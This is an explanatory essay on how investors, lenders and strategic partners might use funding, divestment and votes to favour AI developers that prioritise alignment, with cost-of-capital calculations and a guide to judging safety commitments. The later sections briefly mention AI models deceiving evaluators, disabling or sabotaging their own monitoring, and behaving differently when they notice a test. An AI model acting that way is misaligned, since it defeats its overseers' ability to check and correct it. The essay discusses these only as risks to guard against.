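# Using investor pressure and capital allocation to favour AI developers that prioritise alignment

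## Who finances AI developers and what rights their money carries

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent, while others are part of larger groups, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. The independent developers have spent more than they have earned, so they keep raising money from investors. Some investors hope to use that dependence to influence developers by choosing whom to fund, attaching conditions, or voting their shares. Whether funders can make developers put more into alignment depends first on who the funders are and what they received in return for their money.

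Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It includes testing whether a model deceives its evaluators and monitoring a model that acts on its own inside a company's computers. Most investor campaigns on AI have been about other issues, chiefly privacy, bias and misinformation, usually called responsible AI. The two overlap a little, since a company that regularly tests for bias and publishes the results may find it easier to do the same for deception. But a developer can meet every demand of a privacy campaign without hiring another alignment researcher, so counting every AI campaign as pressure for alignment overstates how much of that pressure there has been.

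A safety-minded investor is one who will give up some return or put in effort to make developers safer. This excludes a fund that avoids AI shares because it expects a crash.

### How much money, and who receives it

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the general public) on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion when it closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The same day, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. SpaceX had set the previous IPO record in June, raising $75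 billion, or $85.7 billion once its banks used their own option, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

About $2 billion of the $119.5 billion went to early shareholders, who sold 23.6 million of the shares, rather than to Anthropic. A company sells new shares or debt in the primary market. Investors trade existing securities in the secondary market, and the company receives nothing from those trades. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), and anyone who bought that day paid another investor. Likewise, the bankrupt estate of the crypto exchange FTX sold shares from its roughly 8 per cent stake in Anthropic in 2024 for a reported $884 million (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). That money went to FTX's creditors. Investors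 can give or refuse a developer money only in the primary market. Selling existing shares can influence the developer only through the share price, if at all.

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of the new money. Earlier in the year, PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment, had put the total capital Anthropic had deployed since its founding at $126.8 billion, only slightly more, and had found no cumulative free cash flow, meaning cash left over after running costs and investment. A company in that position needs investors, and whatever leverage they have comes from that need. Their leverage therefore changes over time, because Anthropic needed investors badly before 20 November and will need them less until it has spent what it raised.

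SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had recently merged with xAI, his AI developer, when it went public (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). It sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors cannot buy or avoid xAI's business without also buying or avoiding the rocket and satellite businesses.

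OpenAI is still private. It confidentially submitted draft listing papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that it would not list that year, and The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* described early talks about raising private money instead. OpenAI has delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

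OpenAI has been slow to raise private money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the first $11 billion in early November, but the company still hadn't raised the rest a month later. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays a Financial Times report in which one adviser had found no wealthy clients who were interested. This shows that investors can turn down even a leading developer, but the doubts in that report concerned OpenAI's valuation and need for cash, so the episode is little evidence of whether investors would refuse on grounds of alignment.

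It also illustrates the *cost of capital*, the yearly return that investors require before they will fund a company. Take a company that will earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. Investors who require 10 per cent will pay $100 billion for it, and those who require 12.5 per cent will pay only $80 billion. (The gap between the two rates is 250 basis points, a basis point being one hundredth of a percentage point.) To raise $5 billion, the owners must sell 5 per cent of the company in the first case and 6.25 per cent in the second. The higher rate also rules out some projects, such as a data centre expected to return 11 per cent a year, which is worth building only at the lower rate. Careless developers would face both effects if enough investors shunned them. In OpenAI's case, the $150 billion cut in valuation only slightly increased the share of the company that must be sold to raise $20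 billion, from about 1.4 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

### Founders and venture funds

Founders usually keep most of the control, although they contribute little of the cash. Venture funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, supply the early money in return for contractual rights. These commonly include a seat on the board or the right to attend its meetings, regular financial information, a veto over a few decisions such as a sale of the company, and the option to invest in the next round. A fund has the most bargaining power just before it signs. After that it can refuse to invest in the next round, but this matters only if no other investor will take its place. The rights tend to end when a company lists on a stock exchange, because private investors' preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares at that point.

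Founders often keep control through *multiple-class shares*, some of which carry more votes than others. If a founder holds 100 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 400 with one vote each, the founder owns a fifth of the company but casts 1,000 of the 1,400 votes, or 71 per cent. Musk has 84 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. A SpaceX shareholder who thinks xAI neglects alignment can argue the case at the annual meeting, but Musk has enough votes to defeat any proposal he opposes.

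### Strategic partners

While AI developers were private, their largest investments came from their suppliers. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, reported in June that Google had committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April, with $10 billion provided immediately and $30 billion only if Anthropic reached milestones. Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. Amazon's commitments to Anthropic total up to $33 billion, partly tied to milestones, according to Augment. Developers spend much of this money on the investors' own chips and cloud services, which is why Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* refers to a "circular economy".

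Milestones are the most promising instrument in this group for a safety-minded funder. They usually concern revenue or computing capacity, but a partner could also make a payment depend on, say, an outside evaluation of a new model. A partner that supplies the chips can also influence the developer through that supply, probably more than through its shares, which often give it very little influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it lists, describes a class of shares meant mainly for strategic partners that has no vote except where the law requires one. The seven companies that paid $26 billion in November bought shares of that class.

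Partners may not want to use their position to influence developers. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, and estimates from its filings put the stake in the mid-to-high teens per cent, as Nolan reported. A partner with gains on that scale has reason to dislike anything that slows the developer's growth, but also to fear a disaster that would wipe out those gains. Google's incentives are more complicated because it both funds Anthropic and competes with it.

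Outside investors can reach the partners more easily than they can reach the developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are publicly listed, have one vote per share, and have no founder with majority control. Their shareholders can ask what the company requires of the developers it funds. This pressure is indirect, and a board can answer that it has no authority over another company's research.

### Sovereign funds

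A sovereign fund invests on behalf of a state. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have bought into Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought into OpenAI. In a private round, such a fund has the same tools as a venture fund, but it has more money and can wait longer for returns. In listed companies, it votes like any other shareholder. Norway's fund, which holds shares in thousands of companies, publishes how it votes.

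Governments could in principle act together with their funds to ask, as investors, for conditions they have not yet written into law. But a state may want influence over the technology, or access to it, more than it wants alignment. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further, with a US sovereign fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies. Such a fund could have a great deal of influence over the companies if its shares carried votes.

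### Public shareholders

The buyer of a listed share gets a vote at the annual meeting, usually including a vote on directors, and can sell the share at any time. In the United States, shareholders who meet certain thresholds can also put a proposal to a vote, though the result usually does not bind the company. How much influence these rights give depends on who else has votes. Anthropic's ordinary shares carry one vote each, for example, but the founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the total vote on most matters.

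Most people who own shares hold them through a fund, and the fund's manager has the vote. *Stewardship* is a fund's use of ownership rights on behalf of the people whose money it manages. A teacher whose pension is in an index fund, which holds every company on a list in fixed proportions, may own a small stake in SpaceX without having decided to. The fund manager decides how to vote those shares and whether to write to the board. The teacher can lobby the manager or change funds.

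Index funds cannot easily withhold money either. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported that funds tracking $5.79 trillion in indexes from one provider, MSCI, had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days of its listing, whatever their investors thought. They had to buy even though the research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half the asking price. Axios expected most institutional investors to spread their money similarly across the large AI companies. These investors have little choice over whom to fund, which leaves them with votes and persuasion. This could make index funds better allies for alignment than stock-pickers, because they cannot leave and they own the rest of the economy too, so an accident at one developer would hurt their other holdings. But that depends on fund managers spending effort on a benefit that rival funds would share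 without doing any of the work.

A company's legal form affects what its directors may do with shareholders' money. Anthropic and, since 2025, OpenAI's operating business are *public benefit corporations*, US companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's purpose, according to its S-1, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If the board of an ordinary company delayed a profitable model by three months for further tests, a shareholder might complain that the directors gave away profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation could reply that the law required them to weigh the public purpose as well. But the law does not require them to delay, and a board that balanced the same interests and released the model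 at once would probably be safe from legal challenge too. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce the balancing, so the public it is meant to benefit cannot.

Axios suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares, which would raise its cost of capital. The shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price, but that offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion first expected, as Faisal noted. Neither figure shows how the legal form affected the share price. Critics cited in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the listing itself to test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

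### Lenders and the cash flow of large groups

Banks and bondholders lend for a fixed return and get no vote. Anthropic, for example, arranged a $2.5 billion credit line with a group of banks in 2025. Lenders' power comes from the loan agreement, which can limit further borrowing, require the borrower to share certain information, or let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower breaks its terms. Lenders often secure AI loans on data centres, chips or long contracts with customers, and care mostly about those. In theory they should care about safety more than shareholders do, because they can lose everything they lent if a gamble fails and gain nothing extra if it pays off. A lender could make alignment a condition of the loan, but such a condition would be new.

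Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories hardly need outside investors. Advertising and other established businesses pay for their research, so investors have no funding round to refuse. Their parent companies do sometimes sell securities. Axios reported that Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, which gave new investors a chance to ask questions. But a company with Alphabet's earnings can find other buyers if some investors refuse. That leaves shareholder votes, and at both Alphabet and Meta the founders hold a majority through shares that carry ten votes each.

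| Developer | Main funders | Lever open to an outside investor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (listed November 2026) | Public shareholders, Amazon, Google, other strategic partners, venture and sovereign funds | Buy new shares or decline them; engage and vote, as a minority on most matters; press Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia as their shareholder |
| OpenAI (private; listing expected in the first half of 2027) | Microsoft, SoftBank, venture and sovereign funds | Join or refuse a private round and negotiate its terms, if large enough to get in; otherwise press Microsoft as its shareholder |
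| xAI (part of SpaceX, listed June 2026) | SpaceX's shareholders and its other businesses | Engage and vote, against Musk's 84 per cent; sell, unless the holding sits in an index fund |
| Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet, listed) | Alphabet's earnings, with some sales of securities | Engage, vote and file proposals, against a founders' majority; question the company when it raises money |
| Meta (listed) | Meta's earnings, with some borrowing | Engage, vote and file proposals, against Mark Zuckerberg's majority; ask for terms as a lender |

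## What moving money between developers can change

Divestment means selling a company's securities, or refusing to hold them, because of its conduct. An investor who divests from a careless AI developer hopes that selling will lower its share price, which would raise its cost of capital and lead it to fund fewer projects. If the investor moves the money to a more careful developer, it should have the opposite effects there, and over some years the careful developer should outgrow the careless one.

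Economists mostly accept that selling a company's shares raises its cost of capital. But their estimates of the increase differ by a factor of more than two hundred, and they disagree about whether a company behaves better or worse when its capital costs more.

### How far selling moves the price

When a safety-minded investor sells shares, somebody else has to buy them, usually someone who cares less about alignment. The price has to fall far enough to attract that buyer. In *The impact of impact investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculate the size of this fall and conclude that it is tiny.

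Suppose investors who own 2 per cent of all wealth sell all their shares in a group of targeted companies. The other investors must now hold those shares as well as their own, and they want a higher expected return for doing so. The increase depends partly on how many extra shares each of them has to take. That number is small if the sellers are few compared with the buyers, or if the targeted companies are a small part of the market.

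It also depends on how much risk the extra shares add. If the targeted shares rise and fall with everything else, a buyer can make room for them by selling other shares, and the portfolio ends up almost as safe as before. The correlation, written ρ, measures how closely they move together. It equals 1 when two groups of shares move in perfect step, and 1 − ρ² is the part of the targeted shares' variation that a buyer cannot offset with other shares. The market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, converts this risk into a return. A 2022 draft of the paper combines these pieces as follows:

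*Change in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × (safety-minded wealth ÷ other wealth) × targeted share of the market × (1 − ρ²)*

Berk and van Binsbergen put the premium at 6 per cent, the wealth of socially conscious investors at 2 per cent, the targeted companies at 27 per cent of the market and the correlation at 0.93. The targeted companies' cost of capital then rises by 0.06 × 0.02 × 0.27 × (1 − 0.93²), or 0.44 basis points, and the published version reaches the same figure. A company with $100 billion of capital would pay about $4.4 million more a year, which is too little to make it cancel any project.

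Berk and van Binsbergen argue that socially responsible investors would have to make up more than 80 per cent of the market for divestment to have a significant effect. *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026) gives the exact figure as 84 per cent for a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital. (ESG, the usual label for this kind of investing, stands for environmental, social and governance.) Some people would dispute the figure of 2 per cent for socially responsible money, since trade bodies count far more. Berk told the business school's magazine, Stanford Business, in *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, that an earlier draft had also tried one trade group's figure. That raised the estimated effect from 0.35 basis points to 8, which he still thought too small to affect investment.

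Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in real share prices. The largest social index fund, run by Vanguard, tracks the FTSE USA 4 Good index, which admits or drops companies as their ESG status changes. If socially responsible money mattered much, a company's share price should jump when it enters the index and drop when it leaves. They found little effect, but their test doesn't rule one out because, as Powell points out, the estimates had close to an even chance of having the wrong sign. The test may also have measured prices at the wrong time. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2024) found that prices moved mainly when investors learned that a green index was going to exist, which a study of later membership changes could miss.

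### An illustrative calculation for AI

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how divestment could affect AI developers. As an illustration, suppose that safety-minded investors shun a group of developers that makes up 15 per cent of the stock market and has a correlation of 0.85 with other shares. The assumed correlation is lower than 0.93 because AI companies' fortunes depend partly on events that matter less to other companies. Then 1 − ρ² is 0.2775. If investors with 2 per cent of wealth take part, the cost of capital rises by 0.06 × 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.2775, or about 0.5 basis points. If investors with 20 per cent take part, the wealth ratio is 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the rise is about 6 basis points.

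The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a company that earns $10 billion a year indefinitely and is worth $100 billion when investors require a 10 per cent annual return.

| Share of wealth taking part | Rise in cost of capital | Extra cost a year on $100 billion of capital | Fall in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.5 basis points | $5 million | 0.05 per cent |
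| 20 per cent | 6 basis points | $62 million | 0.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 basis points | $250 million | 2.4 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 100 basis points | $1 billion | 9 per cent |

Anthropic's shares fell about 13 per cent between the opening and close of their first day of trading. A fall of 0.6 per cent would be hard to notice beside that.

This short form of the formula treats the targeted shares as about as volatile as the market, but AI shares are probably more volatile. If they were one and a half times as volatile, every figure for the cost of capital would be 2.25 times as large, because the effect depends on the square of volatility. The 20 per cent row would then show about 14 basis points. Shunning a single developer would have a smaller effect than shunning the whole group, since other investors can absorb a small block of shares more easily.

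It would also be hard to get investors who hold 20 per cent of wealth to take part. Index funds must hold whatever is in the index, and other investors may move their money the opposite way. *Green Tilts* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2023) found that as the largest institutions shifted towards greener companies, other institutions and households shifted towards more polluting ones.

### Why the effect could be larger

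The formula describes a stock market in which many investors can each take a few more shares. In a private funding round, few institutions can put several billion dollars into one company, and those that do are left with a large holding they cannot easily sell. If two of them refuse, a slightly lower price may not persuade the others to invest more, and the developer may have to raise less or wait. OpenAI's unfinished $20 billion round is an example, although investors held back for reasons other than alignment. So a refusal probably affects OpenAI more than Anthropic, which can now sell new shares to anyone with a brokerage account.

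A developer's need for cash also matters, but less than it may seem. An extra 6 basis points on $100 billion would cost only $62 million a year, even for a developer that spends more than it earns. Investors gain real power over such a developer only if they withhold so much that it cannot raise the money.

Some researchers find much larger price effects, even in public markets. In *Climate capitalists*, Gormsen, Huber and Oh collected what managers said about their cost of capital on conference calls with investors. Until 2016, companies with good and bad environmental scores gave similar figures. Between 2016 and 2023, companies with good scores gave figures that were one percentage point lower on average. That is 100 basis points, compared with Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.44 basis points. The pattern also appeared within companies. Of the 200 largest energy and utility companies, 53 published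 figures for separate divisions, and since 2016 those figures had been about one percentage point lower for divisions such as renewable energy than for fossil fuels.

Managers' beliefs are reasonable to measure because managers decide what to build based on what they think capital costs, so even an overestimate of sustainable investors' power affects what they build. Gormsen and colleagues also found that companies pledged to cut emissions by 10 per cent more for each percentage point of difference in cost between clean and dirty capital in their sector. But companies may not keep their pledges, and the study does not prove that sustainable investing caused the gap. The gap grew almost exactly in line with the assets of sustainable funds, with a correlation of 0.95, but any two things that rose steadily over those years would show a similar correlation.

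Other estimates vary widely. Gormsen and colleagues compared 18 recent papers on the returns that investors expect from clean and dirty companies. Some papers found an effect with the opposite sign to theirs, and some found one almost ten times as large. In a 2024 survey that they cite, 21 per cent of finance academics agreed that companies with social and environmental initiatives enjoy cheaper capital, 23 per cent disagreed and the rest were uncertain.

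If the gap is real, other investors should close it by buying the cheap shares. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Capital Misallocation to ESG Investments with an Environmental Focus* (2026), a US government chapter that criticises such investing, suggests two reasons why they don't. Rating firms disagree about which companies are clean, which makes the trade risky, and private funds respond slowly to changes in price. Both reasons could apply to AI, where investors agree even less about which developers are safe.

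Norway's sovereign fund is a useful test because it is large and publishes the names of the companies it excludes. Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025), in *Ethical exclusions*, found that the excluded companies later earned about 5 per cent more than their risk would explain, and that the extra return disappeared once the fund readmitted them. If exclusion had raised their cost of capital by that much, their share prices should have fallen sharply when the fund announced it. Prices barely reacted, so something else about these companies may explain much of the extra return. Only 14 per cent of the excluded companies acted to get the decision reversed.

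The size of effect needed to matter also depends on how easily a company can change. *Asset Returns as Carbon Taxes* calculates that a 21 basis point difference in required returns would push the median electricity company, which can switch away from coal fairly easily, as hard as a $100 carbon tax. A full percentage point is therefore too strict a test to apply in every case. But most of the improvement in electricity comes from dirty companies cleaning up, because in this scheme a company's cost of capital falls as its emissions fall. A blanket refusal to hold a developer's shares gives it no such reward for improving.

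### What a developer might do when money is dear

Raising a developer's cost of capital helps only if the developer then becomes smaller or safer. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that polluting companies became dirtier per unit of output when capital became more expensive. They used data on US-listed companies from 2002 to 2020 and sorted them each year by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of sales, calling the highest-emitting fifth brown and the lowest-emitting fifth green. Powell reports from the paper that the average brown company emitted 257 times as much as the average green one.

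Hartzmark and Shue studied how companies respond to changes in their cost of capital. Ethical investors could not be shown to cause large enough changes, so the study used other events that make money easier or harder to raise, such as a bad year for the rest of a company's industry or a swing in investors' appetite for shares that pay dividends. A rise of one percentage point in a brown company's cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales, or 4 to 5 tonnes when they measured the cost of debt, or of debt and shares together. Green companies showed no statistically significant change.

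Hartzmark and Shue explain this by the timing of profits. A project that pays C next year, with payments growing at a rate g forever, is worth C ÷ (r − g), where r is the cost of capital. For example, a cement maker with a 10 per cent cost of capital could keep an old kiln that earns $10 million a year, or build a cleaner one that, after building costs, earns $5 million next year and 5 per cent more each year after that. Both are worth $100 million. If the cost of capital rises to 11 per cent, the old kiln is worth $91 million and the cleaner one $83 million, so the company keeps the old kiln.

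Goyal, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this in *Doing Good by Doing Nothing?*. They studied companies that joined one of 55 new stock indexes in 30 countries and so gained shareholders who hold whatever the index contains. Share prices then reacted less to earnings announcements, which eased the pressure on managers and gave them more freedom to spend on the future. Investment and green patents rose, and emissions fell, especially at the heaviest emitters.

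However, the changes Hartzmark and Shue measured are small. The brown company in their calculations emits 1,309 tonnes for every million dollars of sales, so an increase of 6.2 tonnes is about half a per cent. A company that pays more for capital may also produce less, so its total emissions can fall even if each unit of output becomes dirtier. Hartzmark and Shue accept this and say the overall effect of divestment depends on forces they did not measure.

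An AI developer short of money might cut alignment work first. This is an inference from studies of carbon emissions, none of which looked at AI developers, but the reasoning applies fairly well to them. Research into whether models deceive their developers costs money now, and its benefits may come years later, partly to people outside the company, while releasing a new model brings in revenue at once. A developer that needs revenue to survive will also find it harder to delay a release for more tests.

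But a developer short of money might not cut alignment first. Alignment teams probably cost little compared with chips and data centres, so cutting them would save little, and some of their work makes models more reliable and easier to sell. The developer might also train smaller models, or train them later, which could reduce the danger even if it spent less on alignment. On balance, the inference matters most for a developer that cannot complete a funding round, since an extra 6 basis points would hardly change any of these decisions.

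The finding about green companies applies poorly to careful AI developers. An insurer can do little more for the climate because it already emits almost nothing. A careful AI developer, however, trains models as powerful as its rivals' and still has a lot of alignment work to do. It could use cheaper capital to fund more of that work, but it could equally buy more chips.

Investors also need to distinguish leaving AI altogether from moving money between developers. Powell describes Hartzmark and Shue's calculation for a hypothetical brown company and green company, each with $35 billion of sales, where the green one gets capital that is a percentage point cheaper. If the two are in different industries, total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. If they compete in the same industry, emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. The results differ because customers can switch only between similar products.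 A builder can buy from a cleaner cement maker but cannot use insurance in place of cement, so raising cement companies' cost of capital barely reduces how much cement they make. Both changes are tiny for a company that emits about 46 million tonnes, but they favour choosing between rivals over leaving the industry.

Moving money from a careless AI developer to a careful one is closer to the example of the two cement makers, because many business customers can switch from one model to another. The important difference is that a careful developer that wins customers also gains the money to train more powerful models, and its rivals may then hurry to keep up. So an investor has to believe that a larger careful developer makes the world safer. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) says the usual aim of shifting a portfolio in this way is to help companies that already behave well grow faster.

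The alternative is to reward companies for improving. Powell notes that Hartzmark and Shue's criticism does not apply to engagement or to funds that back companies making credible improvements. But investors can easily reward the wrong improvements. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds favoured companies with large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easiest for companies that emit almost nothing. A fund would make the same mistake with AI if it rewarded a software company for an excellent safety record when that company trains no powerful models.

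### Funding what others would refuse

The counterfactual effect of an investment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the investor. This effect is close to zero for most purchases of shares in a leading developer. When Anthropic listed, the banks sold extra shares, and the stock still closed above the offer price. A safety-minded fund that bought $100 million of the offering almost certainly took the place of another buyer, and Anthropic received the same money either way.

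Berk and van Binsbergen argue that how much an investor's decision changes depends on a project's net present value, which is the value today of everything it will earn minus what it costs. If that value is positive, refusing to fund the project achieves little because somebody else will fund it. If it is negative, the project exists only if someone is willing to lose money on it. Suppose a company that tests models for deception needs $100 million and will earn $80 million in today's value. A safety-minded investor who funds it gives up $20 million and can take credit for the whole company. If the same investor bought $100 million of a popular developer's shares instead, they would give up nothing but have almost no effect.

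Some investors accept lower returns for a cause. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) found that venture funds with a social or environmental aim earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary venture funds. They estimated that investors had knowingly accepted 2.5 to 3.7 points of that. This is a substantial sacrifice, since over ten years $100 million grows to about $405 million at 15 per cent a year but only $311 million at 12 per cent.

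An investor who funds projects that ordinary investors have refused may be funding bad ones, and if they expect to lose money, they can't use profit to tell which are bad. If the money goes to a developer's alignment team, the developer may spend less of its own money on that team. The chance to provide money that others won't also disappears as a company succeeds. Anthropic's early investors may have had that chance, but nobody buying its shares now does.

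These distinctions matter when judging large claims about what investors could do. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) estimates that 1 per cent of managed assets could mobilise $330 billion, which implies total assets of $33 trillion. The $330 billion would be more than two and a half times all the capital that Anthropic had used between its founding and PitchBook's count earlier in 2026. Its effect would depend almost entirely on what the investors did with it.

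If they sold $330 billion of careless developers' shares to other investors, the developers' cash would not change, but their cost of capital would rise. If we generously assume that the $33 trillion is the whole market and that the developers again make up 15 per cent of it, the sellers would have $2.2 trillion between them, or 6.7 per cent of all wealth. The formula then gives a rise of about 1.8 basis points, or $18 million a year on $100 billion of capital.

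If these investors bought new shares in careful developers, the companies would receive the cash, but much of it would replace money that others would have supplied. The $330 billion would have its full effect only if all of it funded work that others refuse to fund. At the rates that Barber and colleagues found, investors would then give up roughly $8 billion to $12 billion a year in returns. That amount would pay for a great deal of alignment research, and it is a fairer measure of the investors' contribution than $330 billion. Pension funds would find it hard to give up those returns because they have a duty to their members.

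Tomei and colleagues would reply that investors need not sacrifice anything. They argue that AI risk is also a business risk, and that insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' own checks would make carelessness cost companies money. In their formula, the value of an investment is its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty that grows with the investor's dislike of risk, so a developer that made its results more predictable would attract ordinary investors. But they point out that the expected return leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately includes it, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

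### When customers pay for safety

Customers may make some safety work profitable without help from investors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a mathematical model of when this happens. In this model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The AI lowers their costs but sometimes causes an accident, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The businesses, not the developer, pay for these accidents.

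The developer still has a reason to care about safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. It decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains over its fee with each business. The businesses may add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. The cost of accidents falls with diminishing returns as safety data grows, in proportion to 1 ÷ N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data and β measures how easily the model learns from it. If β is one half, halving the cost takes four times as much data.

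In Tsoy's model, the developer spends more on safety when the market is larger, when safety training does more to reduce the cost of accidents, and when the developer has more bargaining power. It also spends more when it has more customers, because one round of training makes the AI safer for all of them. With enough customers, the developer may do so much safety training that the customers do none themselves. Customers may do less when the developer does more, but this never reduces the total amount of safety training.

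The developer may still do too little training. Suppose that further training would cost $6 million and save each of ten businesses $1 million. The total saving would be $10 million, so the training is worth doing. But if the developer can bargain for only half of what each business saves, it earns $5 million and loses $1 million. The businesses would gladly cover that loss jointly, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others. By contrast, the businesses themselves generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each invests partly to win customers from the rest.

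A subsidy to the developer could close that gap. Tsoy has a government in mind, but a safety-minded investor who accepted a lower return could in principle do the same. The investor would need to know that the developer would not have done the work anyway. Developers often would have worked on preventing toxic language or bad advice without a subsidy, because customers notice these failures and pay to avoid them.

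The model has only one developer, so it cannot show whether competition between developers would raise or lower spending on safety. It also assumes that AI does not let one business drive the others out of the market, and it leaves out catastrophic risks, the omission that matters most for alignment. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but it gains almost nothing if the developer checks whether an unreleased model would sabotage its own monitoring. Because customers are unlikely to fund that check, an investor's money is more likely to make a difference there than in work that makes the chatbot more polite.

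## How to tell which developers prioritise alignment

Moving money from careless developers to careful ones can help only if investors can tell them apart. Developers publish a great deal about safety, but outsiders can't see most alignment work, and the developers' own staff write most of what outsiders read about it. Investors can therefore judge a sign of priority by how much a careless developer would have to spend to imitate it. Holding back a profitable model for three months could cost billions of dollars, so it is stronger evidence than a statement of values, which costs almost nothing.

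### Money, staff and computing power

The most direct sign is the share of a developer's resources that goes to alignment work. Money, skilled researchers and chips are scarce, so a developer that uses them for alignment gives up other uses. The share matters as well as the amount. If a developer raises the computing power it uses for alignment from 2 units to 4 while its total grows from 20 to 80, it can truthfully say it has doubled its effort, even though the share has halved from 10 per cent to 5.

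Developers can also inflate the figure by defining "safety" broadly. A company can count people who filter offensive content, keep out hackers or make a chatbot more reliable alongside those who study whether models deceive their evaluators, since all of them work on safety in some sense. An investor should therefore ask about specific tasks, for example how many people work full time on detecting deception and how much computing power they used last quarter.

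Figures for the money, staff and computing power that developers devote to alignment are hard to get. US accounting rules require companies to report a total for research and development, but not a separate figure for alignment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine developers on 37 indicators, covers published safety research but has no indicator for spending, staff numbers or computing power. Outsiders can count papers and their authors, read job advertisements and watch who leaves, but departures are ambiguous. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, so his leaving is little evidence that Anthropic invests less than its rivals.

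### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling dangerous models. It lists the abilities the developer tests for, the test results that would make it act, and what it would then do. A useful commitment might be not to release a model that disables its own monitoring in more than 1 per cent of tests. A promise to "take appropriate measures" if a model seems risky commits the company to nothing. It also matters who can order a halt, and whether anyone outside the company would find out if it ignored its own rules.

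Most frameworks are weak on these points. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found thresholds at xAI but no procedure linking a breach to a release decision.

Frameworks are easy to write, and several governments now expect them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A new framework may therefore show only that a company is complying with the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions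 on models used inside the company. This matters for alignment because a model working on a developer's own code could do damage before any customer sees it.

### Test results and incidents

Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, but good results are weaker evidence of alignment than they look. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, warned in March that a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model better aligned or merely taught it to pass the tests. An investor can learn more from whether a developer publishes bad results and whether it describes its methods well enough for others to repeat them.

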